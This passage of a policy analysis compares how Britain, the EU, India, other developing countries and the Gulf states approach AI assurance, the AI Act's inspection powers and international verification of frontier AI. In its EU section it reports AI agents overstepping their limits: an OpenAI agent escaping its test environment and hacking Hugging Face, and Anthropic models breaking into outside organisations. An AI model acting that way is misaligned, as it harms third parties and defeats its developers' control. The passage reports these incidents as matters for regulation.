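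There is no treaty to pay for inspectors, so supporters of British verification work usually begin with an existing market, AI assurance, the business of testing AI and certifying it for customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it already supports 12,500 British jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government has estimated that with the right policies it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help private testing firms get started and to set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, which the national accreditation service could then use to certify firms.

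They consider Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, especially important. Safety institutes in several countries, including the United States, already use it. If it became the standard tool, British firms would have a ready supply of trained staff, and the institute would keep some influence over how everyone tests models. A common tool might also weaken the companies' complaint that each country tests differently.

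Almost all of this is developer evaluation again, so the £20 billion is not an estimate of the value of treaty verification. The blogger tomsmilton makes a more relevant proposal in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, which is that Britain should invest in tools that would let countries coordinate on developing and deploying AI. He argues that this would bring economic and diplomatic leverage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri likewise suggest that the institute and ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, could make verification a "big bet". They think Britain is well placed because the institute does not belong to either superpower.

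Britain could start on this without waiting for the United States or China to agree, as Sweden did with its seismic work. The commercial side is less certain. Customers will pay for a certificate that a chatbot is safe to use in a hospital, but governments are the only obvious buyers of treaty verification, and they have not yet signed a treaty.

ARIA's independence could also become a problem. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained to Narayan that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while keeping his public post. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), calls this a clear conflict of interest. Even if ARIA handled the matter properly, a Chinese official asked to trust British verification tools could easily cite Clifford's role as a reason not to.

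### What Britain seems to want

There is strong evidence that the British government is worried about AI safety. It published its own experts' warning that developers lack reliable methods of control. The November budget also gave another £500 million to a group of purposes that includes testing frontier AI and defending public services against cyberattack. A government motivated by safety should also be willing to have its own developers checked, and the Compact does not exempt British ones. The lack of an exemption is weaker evidence than it looks, because Britain has few frontier developers to protect. The obvious one, Google DeepMind, is based in London but has an American owner.

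The evidence that Britain also wants international standing is about as good. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal. In November he spoke of Britain's "convening role", offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and named the proposed agreement after a British city. The business committee wrote that exports of AI assurance could maximise British influence over how AI develops. Wanting this influence is consistent with sincere concern about safety, because a government that fears a technology and has a respected institute for testing it has good reason to promote the institute.

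A dominance motive is harder to find. When Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", he was contrasting governments with AI companies, whose leaders he had just been telephoning. The remark doesn't read as a complaint about the superpowers, since the American government is also elected. Narayan's remark that technology changes "the balance of power in society" is likewise about who gains and loses within a country.

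In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, proposed that Britain work with other middle powers on AI. This is better evidence that Britain fears domination by the superpowers. A government with that fear might well start there, but so would one that merely wanted more suppliers or more allies at the G20. Kendall also gave an assurance about Britain's relationship with the United States, which suggests that she did not want Washington to take the plan as a challenge. The assurance is only weak evidence against a fear of domination, since a nervous ally would give it whatever it privately thought, but there is still little evidence for such a fear.

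Britain's requests also suggest that domination is not its main fear. A government that mainly feared domination would likely demand limits on both superpowers, and Britain has proposed none. Its efforts to keep early access to American models show that it wants evidence of its own, but that access also helps it defend British networks. Britain is also an unusual middle power. It has nuclear weapons, though it relies on American missiles to carry them, and it is one of the United States' closest allies, so its leaders probably expect to lose less than most middle powers would if the United States gains a decisive lead.

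Such a government could still come to want limits for safety reasons. In the inequality d(pD + qC) > (1 − f)B, with the same illustrative values as before, limits are worth having once pD + qC exceeds 6. If the likely winner is a friend (D = 10) and the chance of a decisive lead is 20%, pD is only 2. The government would then accept limits if it put the chance of catastrophe above 4%. The institute's directors gave no probability of catastrophe, and their letter is compatible with figures above or below 4%. But if the government's estimate rose past that threshold, Britain could quickly come to want limits without any change in how it sees the United States.

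### Britain has already signed something else

The main obstacle to the Compact is that the G20 has agreed on a different approach. In September 2026 all its members, including Britain, backed the Carolina Principles, an American-led text that discourages governments from creating new regulators for AI. Burnham is therefore asking them to add to a position they took a few months ago.

The Compact could probably coexist with the Principles if it relied on voluntary testing by bodies like the institute, which is neither new nor a regulator. But an international body with the power to enter laboratories, demand records or stop a training run would look very much like the kind of regulator that the Principles discourage. Britain can probably get agreement to checks that companies are free to refuse, though it discovered in September that such checks are weak.

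The American position has moved somewhat since then. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. This is close to what Burnham wants on openness, and he deliberately borrowed Trump's word "guardrails" when he spoke to MPs. Incident reporting may therefore be the easiest part of the Compact to agree on, while inspection by outsiders may be the hardest.

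Britain's close ties to Washington help it to see American models, but they may make it a less convincing broker in Beijing. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both superpowers. Both are G20 members, so Britain will have the chance to ask them for it.

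## The European Union: sovereignty, and a legal right to examine foreign models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has had the legal power to make developers of advanced AI models hand over documents and open the models to examination. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. Britain has to ask companies for the same documents and access. The EU's power applies only to companies that sell in Europe, so it covers American and Chinese companies that do, but not their governments.

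### A product and a dependence

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI as a product that must be safe before anyone sells it in the European market. EU institutions also argue, in their "technological sovereignty" policy, that Europe relies too much on foreign AI.

The second way of talking is mostly about industry. When the Commission adopted its plan for spreading AI through European business in October 2025, its technology chief said the aim was to make the EU "a true AI Continent" and its companies more competitive (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). The sovereignty package that followed in June 2026 included a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Machinery Goes Live with Scientific Panel Appointment*. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large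 data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings notes that the public commitment has shrunk since the Commission announced the idea in early 2025.

Enforcement of the AI Act began three days after that tender opened, and Fortune (2026) described the new enforcement team as part of the same sovereignty strategy. The two policies help each other in one way, because market rules give Europe some influence over companies it cannot replace. But the Commission's strongest sanction is to take a model off the market, and the more European hospitals and factories depend on the model, the more this would hurt Europe. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". Even France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft as a financier and customer.

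In May 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this in 2026. She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, not for limits on AI, and she did not suggest that one country might gain a decisive lead. The Commission usually describes more immediate threats from advanced AI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen warned that AI can produce tools for exploiting software flaws within minutes or hours, at a fraction of the cost of human experts.

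### France's priorities

Member states disagree about how to balance the two policies, and France has generally put sovereignty ahead of regulation. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral, a French developer of such models, was then a few months old. The final Act included binding rules for these models.

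France was also reluctant to let the EU join Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, though it eventually relented. If France's main worry is dependence, that would explain why it resisted both Pax Silica and European rules that might hold back a French company. But France does not want to exclude the Americans. Tanner and colleagues recount that when France hosted the G7 summit in June 2026, it invited the heads of Mistral and several American AI companies to join the leaders for lunch.

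Rivalry between member states also weakens the common effort. Brookings describes them competing over who will host the computing, whose company will lead and who will pay. A government that wants to protect a national champion may not support strict inspection at home. None of these AI policies resembles the satellite agency that France proposed in 1978.

### From 10^25 FLOP to a fine

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and include the models behind chatbots. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of Article 2.

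Under Article 51, the law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold. The company can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it has comparable capabilities or impact.

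Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once the company knows that it will. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

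If the Commission doubts that a company is complying, it can demand documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers are not good enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials or appointed experts ask for the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and their access can go beyond what the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see what they test. Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if there is apparent evidence of a breach.

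Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for refusing information or access, though Christoph gives it as 1%.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Articles 51 to 55, 88 to 94 and 101 unchanged, along with the exclusions for military use and research. It changed Article 56 so that the Commission now assesses whether a code of practice is adequate but can no longer give the code general legal validity. It also amended Article 64 to require adequate resources for the AI Office.

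The more interesting change is to Article 75, which concerns AI systems, the finished applications built on models. When a company builds a system on its own model, the AI Office can now inspect the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. But the premises must be in the EU, so the Office has no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

### The first disputes

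Before August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill, much as Britain does. In the spring of 2026 it pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos. OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model of its own, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, citing short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once its powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic did offer the model to the cybersecurity agency.

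Two accidents led to the first real test of the EU's legal right to examine foreign models. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Then Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Reuters reported that the Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

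The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Regnier told companies to get their models under control and said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases.

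Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The known steps so far are requests and warnings, which are much milder than a fine or a recall.

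This investigation faces a serious legal problem. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that the two incidents therefore fall outside it. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials and may not include an accidental escape. The Commission could instead argue that both companies already sell models in Europe and must show that those models are secure. If the lawyers are right, the EU can examine models only once they are on the market, which excludes the experiments in which these accidents happened.

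The AI Office is also short of staff. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, while a study that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve.

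### What the Commission would learn about a model kept at home

Suppose an American company that already sells chatbots in Europe trains a new model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the threshold. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it should notify the Commission during training. The Commission would then learn that the model existed and roughly how much compute had gone into it. But if the company said it had no plans to sell the model there, it could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission, because the Act applies to models that reach the European market.

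The company now uses the model internally for six months, writing software and doing AI research. It is unclear whether the Act covers this. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, exempts models used purely for internal purposes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital cannot widen the scope set by Article 2, so the company would have a good defence. The Commission probably could not insist on testing the new model, but it could still ask about the security of the models the company already sells, and a worried employee could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

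This delay would matter a great deal if AI could give someone a decisive lead. Six months of unseen internal use would take up half of the 12-month response time in Gan's example.

Next, the company sells a smaller model in Europe, with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Its training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, so at first sight the company owes only the basic documentation. However, the Act's count of training compute includes the work of generating synthetic data, meaning training material that another AI wrote. The large model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 2 × 10^12. If it wrote 3.5 trillion of the small model's 10 trillion tokens, that would add

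3.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^12 = 7 × 10^24 FLOP,

and bring the total to exactly 10^25. Any more, and the small model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

At this point the Commission could demand the small model's weights and test it thoroughly. It could also ask where the training data came from, which would lead it to the large model that the company had kept to itself. The sale would therefore give the Commission a legal reason to ask about the large model, though only after months of use, and perhaps without any right to test it.

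The Commission still would not learn how many chips the company had or what else it was training. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a special version for the Pentagon. It also does not cover an American or Chinese state laboratory that sells nothing in Europe, so a superpower could keep its most dangerous program away from the Commission by not putting it on sale there.

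The American government might also intervene, as it did when it cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. If it forbade a company to give weights to European officials, the company would have to break American law, pay a European fine or leave the European market. The Commission has legal power over the company but not over the American government, so Europe might have to manage without the model.

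### Whether the rules target American companies

American officials have long complained that European digital rules are aimed at American companies. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms. That August, Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, he said, discriminated against American technology and spared Chinese companies. The European Commission replies that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply to everyone.

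The wording of the AI Act supports the Commission. Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI for a comparable model. The fines could even take a larger share of a small European developer's turnover, because €15 million is more than 3% for any company that turns over less than €500 million a year.

The American case is stronger on the rules' effects. A compute threshold mostly catches the companies with the most compute, most of which are American. Both known disputes under the model rules are with American companies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also describes a case the Commission opened against X under a different law in January 2026, before these powers existed, over sexual images made with its Grok tool.

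The Digital Omnibus gives the Americans another argument. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI, such as AI used in recruitment or built into medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules affect many European manufacturers. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The official reason is that the technical standards for high-risk AI were late, which is plausible, since the code of practice for general-purpose models had been ready for a year. American firms that sell high-risk systems also benefit from the delay. It is also hard to blame the Commission for questioning OpenAI and Anthropic first, since their agents broke into other organisations. A similar accident at Mistral would be a much better test of whether the Commission treats European companies the same way.

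The Act may well constrain Chinese developers less than American ones, even though Virkkunen said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Where a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, the Commission cannot recall copies already downloaded. Fines and sales bans also threaten a company less if it earns little in Europe. The EU therefore has more power over companies from the United States, its ally, than over those from China, its rival, which is odd if the purpose is to restrain both superpowers.

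### Checks on a market, not on a state

Safety explains much of what the EU has done. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological attacks, loss of control and cyberattacks among the dangers. On 9 October 2026 the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control and recursive self-improvement. The EU has also accepted checks on its own developers, as one would expect of a government worried about safety. The military exclusion is slight evidence against a safety motive, because it spares European armed forces too. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission could not easily have included military uses.

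The EU also wants its own evidence instead of relying on what a superpower chooses to share, and it openly worries about dependence, both of which would fit a fear of domination. Yet the AI Act doesn't limit how much compute a company may use or how capable its models may become. In the earlier model, sovereignty spending lowers *D*, the loss Europe would suffer if someone else won, but unlike a treaty, it is not meant to lower the chance that anyone wins. Von der Leyen's forecast might have led the Commission to go further, but the official response was mainly to build more European AI.

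The EU also shows signs of the other two motives. The Commission wanted access to Mythos partly so that Europe could defend its networks, which has more to do with using the model than with checking its maker. The desire for standing is harder to separate from the other motives. Christoph observes that regulators elsewhere are watching the AI Office and could build on its findings, and the EU has often gained influence when other countries copied its rules.

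None of this is a request for treaty verification. At the United Nations dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. Such a baseline would help governments agree on the dangers, but it would not let them check an American or Chinese state program.

The EU has some of what a treaty inspectorate would need. Its new rules cover how to choose independent experts, how to protect trade secrets and what level of access to demand, and any agreement that included model tests would have to settle the same points. The Commission also has decades of experience with verification, because its inspectors check civil nuclear material across the member states under the 1957 Euratom treaty. Those states accepted the inspections as a condition of membership. The AI Act gives the Commission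 no comparable right to inspect AI programs run by governments, including those of member states.

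## India and other developing countries: access before inspection

The EU can demand documents from OpenAI because OpenAI wants to sell in Europe. India has a very large market too, so its government could try something similar. Instead it has mostly asked for the chips, data and models that Indians need to build and use AI themselves. Developing countries as a group have made much the same request at the United Nations. Many of their ministers also complain that a few countries hold too much power over AI, but they rarely ask for checks on the United States and China.

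### India's AI mission

India's national AI mission aims to provide more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a recent high-end chip manages during training, together they perform about 1.5 × 10^19 a second. In three months they could train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations (FLOP), twelve times the threshold at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

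That estimate is generous, because some of the chips may be older or weaker, and the government could not easily give one project all of the public infrastructure for three months when many others use it. But the estimate suggests that an international limit on large training runs could restrict India as well as the superpowers, so officials seeking more chips have some reason to be wary of such a limit.

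Kavita Bhatia, the mission's chief operating officer, and the policy adviser Anurag Deb want developing countries to move from being "AI takers" to "AI makers", The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reports. India has also proposed MAITRI, a platform through which countries would share compute, data and models. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that Saurabh Garg, the official presenting MAITRI, compared it to India's national identity and payment systems, which the state built once for many services to use. The comparison fits compute less well, because an identity system can serve another user with almost no extra resources, while a chip that is training one country's model cannot train another's at the same time. Countries other than the United States and China also hold only about a tenth of the known supercomputing power.

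### The New Delhi declaration

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in the series that began at Bletchley and the first held in a developing country. Nidhi Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the summits' focus shifted between Bletchley and New Delhi, from existential risk to the spread and use of AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the other leaders that technology should serve welfare rather than power, and called for transparent "glass-box" safety rules (Digital Watch, *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1*, 2026). Many speakers warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth in a few nations (Digital Watch, *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2*, 2026).

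On compute, the signatories of the summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) recognise that AI resources should be cheaper and easier to get, and they "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Taking note of a document is weaker than endorsing it, and the signatories also describe the charter as voluntary and non-binding. The Carnegie Endowment calls the charter a collective commitment, which seems too strong.

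On safety, the signatories recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practices. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is fairly short. The declaration contains nothing on verification, and it sets no limit on any country's AI, so an inspector would have nothing to verify.

Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A text that all these governments could sign was unlikely to contain an inspection clause, so the lack of one is weak evidence of what India itself would want, and India's own statements are better evidence.

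### What India and its allies said at the United Nations

In June 2026 India's ambassador to the United Nations, Harish Parvathaneni, asked the UN's new scientific panel on AI not to focus solely on risk, but to give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit from AI (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He also urged the panel to stay within its agreed mandate and avoid "policy prescription".

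India wants the UN's main panel of AI experts to keep to technical questions, which may seem surprising from a government that hoped the UN would check the superpowers. But Sweden's seismic experts did the same, which made it easier for American and Soviet experts to join them. The AI panel's leaders seem to agree with India. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders declined to make policy recommendations because doing so would politicise their evidence.

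At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's minister of state for external affairs, supported human oversight and the prevention of misuse. But he said that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shaping an AI future that is safe* (2026). This leaves open what India would support once those gaps close.

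Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, which includes India. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for technology transfer, new sources of voluntary finance and more practical help from UN agencies. It proposed to judge the dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology. It endorsed transparency and human oversight but did not mention verification. South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, makes the same case in nearly the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), and adds that a handful of large economies cannot decide AI governance alone.

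The bloc's full name is the Group of 77 and China, and Uruguay was speaking for China too, so it was very unlikely to propose inspections of Chinese data centres. A member that wanted both superpowers checked would have had to say so separately. India spoke separately in Geneva, and IANS reports no such request.

### What the consultation can show

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the six months before it, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only kind of respondent to put capacity-building first, and most other kinds put safety first, according to the technology news site IT-Online. Its report of the opening day does not give the number of responses behind this result.

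The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reproduced the question in its own submission. Respondents saw seven themes and could select up to four as priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", so they could choose both capacity-building and safety. Suppose 100 governments answered and 90 selected capacity-building. If the ranking comes from counting selections, capacity-building would rank above safety whether 85 governments selected safety or only 20 did, so the ranking would not show how many governments want urgent action on safety.

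The ranking is decent evidence that governments want access, but very weak evidence about whether they want verification, which was not one of the seven themes. The nearest themes were "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and "Transparency, accountability, and human oversight". A government could have selected one of these because it wanted inspectors in American and Chinese laboratories, or because it only wanted safer chatbots in its schools. The question also asked about respondents' own engagement, so a government with few engineers and no large data centres might have chosen capacity-building because it could work on that, even if it considered superpower AI the greatest danger it faced.

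The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the meeting's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw governments and other participants converging: AI's promise for development, divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these involves checking whether a state keeps to an agreed limit.

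People outside government went somewhat further. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants at one gathering in Geneva pressed for agreed red lines, rules requiring developers to keep their systems controllable, and a safety system whose experts and funding were not all in the West. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, brought up verification systems at a side event while arguing that countries can still cooperate (G20 Interfaith Forum, 2026). She belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders, and does not represent a government.

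### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July, nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the founders.

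Eight more governments, including those of Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). At a Chinese briefing in November, a spokesman said that there were 38 founding members and that China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to the blogger Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

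The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also said the country will pay for 5,000 AI research projects, as well as training programs and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

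There is no sign that members will be able to check one another. The official summary of the agreement, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), commits the organisation to beneficial, safe and fair AI but mentions no limits on members' AI programs and no means of inspecting them. RCC's list of functions does not include inspection either. A right for 37 other countries to inspect Chinese laboratories would be a surprising omission, though a summary can leave out a clause.

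Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which experts described the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments. The experts also thought it had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with TNW's count of ten. They believed China had helped other countries more by publishing open models than through diplomacy.

Open models give a developing country some protection, because once it has downloaded a model's weights, it can keep using the model whatever the American or Chinese government decides. But it has no influence over what Chinese companies train later, or over whether they keep publishing weights. The same experts had noticed Chinese developers becoming less open under commercial pressure.

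Kazakhstan belongs to both superpowers' groups. In June it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, and in July it signed the Shanghai agreement, after which its president praised China's leadership. Kazakhstan may be hedging against domination by either superpower, or it may simply want chips from one and models from the other. The experts reported that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, which suggests that access is at least a common reason for joining.

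### Brazil and Rwanda

Brazil gives the United Nations a larger role than India does. In New Delhi it argued that only the UN could provide inclusive governance of AI, according to Digital Watch's summary of the leaders' session. Developing countries are the majority of UN members, and each superpower has only one vote in the General Assembly, so Brazil's position is closer than India's to asking for a restraint on the superpowers. But Brazil was talking about who should make the rules and did not propose a way to check compliance.

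Five months later Brazil joined the Shanghai organisation, which has no Western members. The two positions are formally compatible, since the agreement follows the UN Charter and the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. But if Brazil had insisted on universal institutions as a check on great powers, it would probably have hesitated to join an organisation that China had designed and would host. It more likely wanted a share of whatever the organisation would offer.

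Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, is courting some of the companies that inspectors would need to examine. In July he helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission with the heads of Salesforce and the UN's telecommunications agency. According to Tanner and colleagues, the commission brings heads of government together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, and has made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

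### Why a share of the technology may seem enough

These governments object to concentrated power, as a government with a dominance motive would, but they do not demand limits on both superpowers or inspectors of their own. They usually seek a share of the technology instead. A share would help protect them from high prices or a sudden loss of supply, but it would do little against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. India could have ten times as many chips as it plans and still be unable to resist a country that could disarm all its rivals. Seeking a share makes most sense for a government that expects AI to be very important economically but not to give any state a decisive advantage.

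Developing countries may also have more to gain from AI than richer ones, if it can partly make up for a shortage of doctors and teachers. In the earlier model, limits reduce a government's benefit from AI by (1 − f)B. With *f* at 0.7, doubling *B* from 10 to 20 raises that loss from 3 to 6. The government that saw both domination and catastrophe as real but moderate dangers gained 3.5 from limits, which is less than 6, so it would now reject them even though its fears had not changed.

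India's conduct partly reflects a desire for international standing. Parvathaneni reminded the UN that the New Delhi summit was the first of its kind in the Global South, and he wanted developing countries to help shape AI governance. India has sought this influence by hosting the summit and speaking for poorer countries, but it has not offered to inspect anyone's AI programs. In 1986, it was one of six countries that offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests.

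### Could the United Nations check the superpowers anyway?

A single UN agreement covering both access and oversight might give a government a check on dominance even if it hadn't asked for one. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, proposes a roadmap in which governments would negotiate one framework that included a common method for evaluating frontier models and tied governance to equitable access. A country that joined for the technology would also be supporting the evaluations. In Geneva, Guterres likewise included both kinds of aim in his priorities, which IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

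Capacity-building could also make later inspections possible. The Group of 77 wants help for regulators, universities and research centres, and a country needs trained people before it can send out inspectors or judge their findings. On this view, Kirti Vardhan Singh used "first" to describe the right order of work, not as a polite refusal.

This argument has some merit, but common evaluations of frontier models would still be developer evaluation and would not reveal a hidden data centre or a military program. The agreement would also need American and Chinese consent. France's proposed satellite agency never came into being, even though the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 for its first study. The White House adviser whom the United States sent to Geneva talked mainly about growth and adoption. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it is far from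 able to run an inspectorate.

### How inspection could cost a country its chips

Developing countries might also oppose verification because they fear that suppliers would use it as a reason to deny them chips. Inspectors need to know where chips are to enforce a limit on training, so suppliers could refuse to sell to any country that cannot account for every chip, secure its data centres to a high standard or admit inspectors at short notice. Poor countries would find these conditions hardest to meet, and a supplier could turn them away without showing that they had broken any rule.

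The Indian and G77 statements do not raise this fear. The G77's insistence on sovereignty and "policy space" comes closest, so it is only an inference that the fear affects these countries' position. The fear would still be reasonable. The United States drew up a plan to ration advanced chips by country, but later withdrew it. India, which rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, spent decades under restrictions on nuclear trade after its 1974 test.

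Even a small chance of losing supply can change the decision. Take again the government that sees both dangers as moderate, with *B* back at 10. It gains 3.5 from limits and pays 3, so it accepts them. Now suppose there is a probability *r* that suppliers use the inspection rules to refuse it chips, which would leave it with 20% of AI's benefits instead of 70%. The expected cost becomes

3 + 5r,

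and it reaches 3.5 when *r* is 10%. Above that, the government turns down a treaty that it would otherwise have signed. Negotiators could lower *r* by guaranteeing supply to every country that passes inspection, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology.

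## The Gulf states: accepting American checks in return for chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has already made roughly this deal with the United States. Its main AI company, G42, has removed Chinese equipment, accepted audits and offered American officials a live view of who uses its American chips. Saudi Arabia has accepted security and reporting conditions on the chips it buys. Neither government has publicly asked for a view of American AI programs in return.

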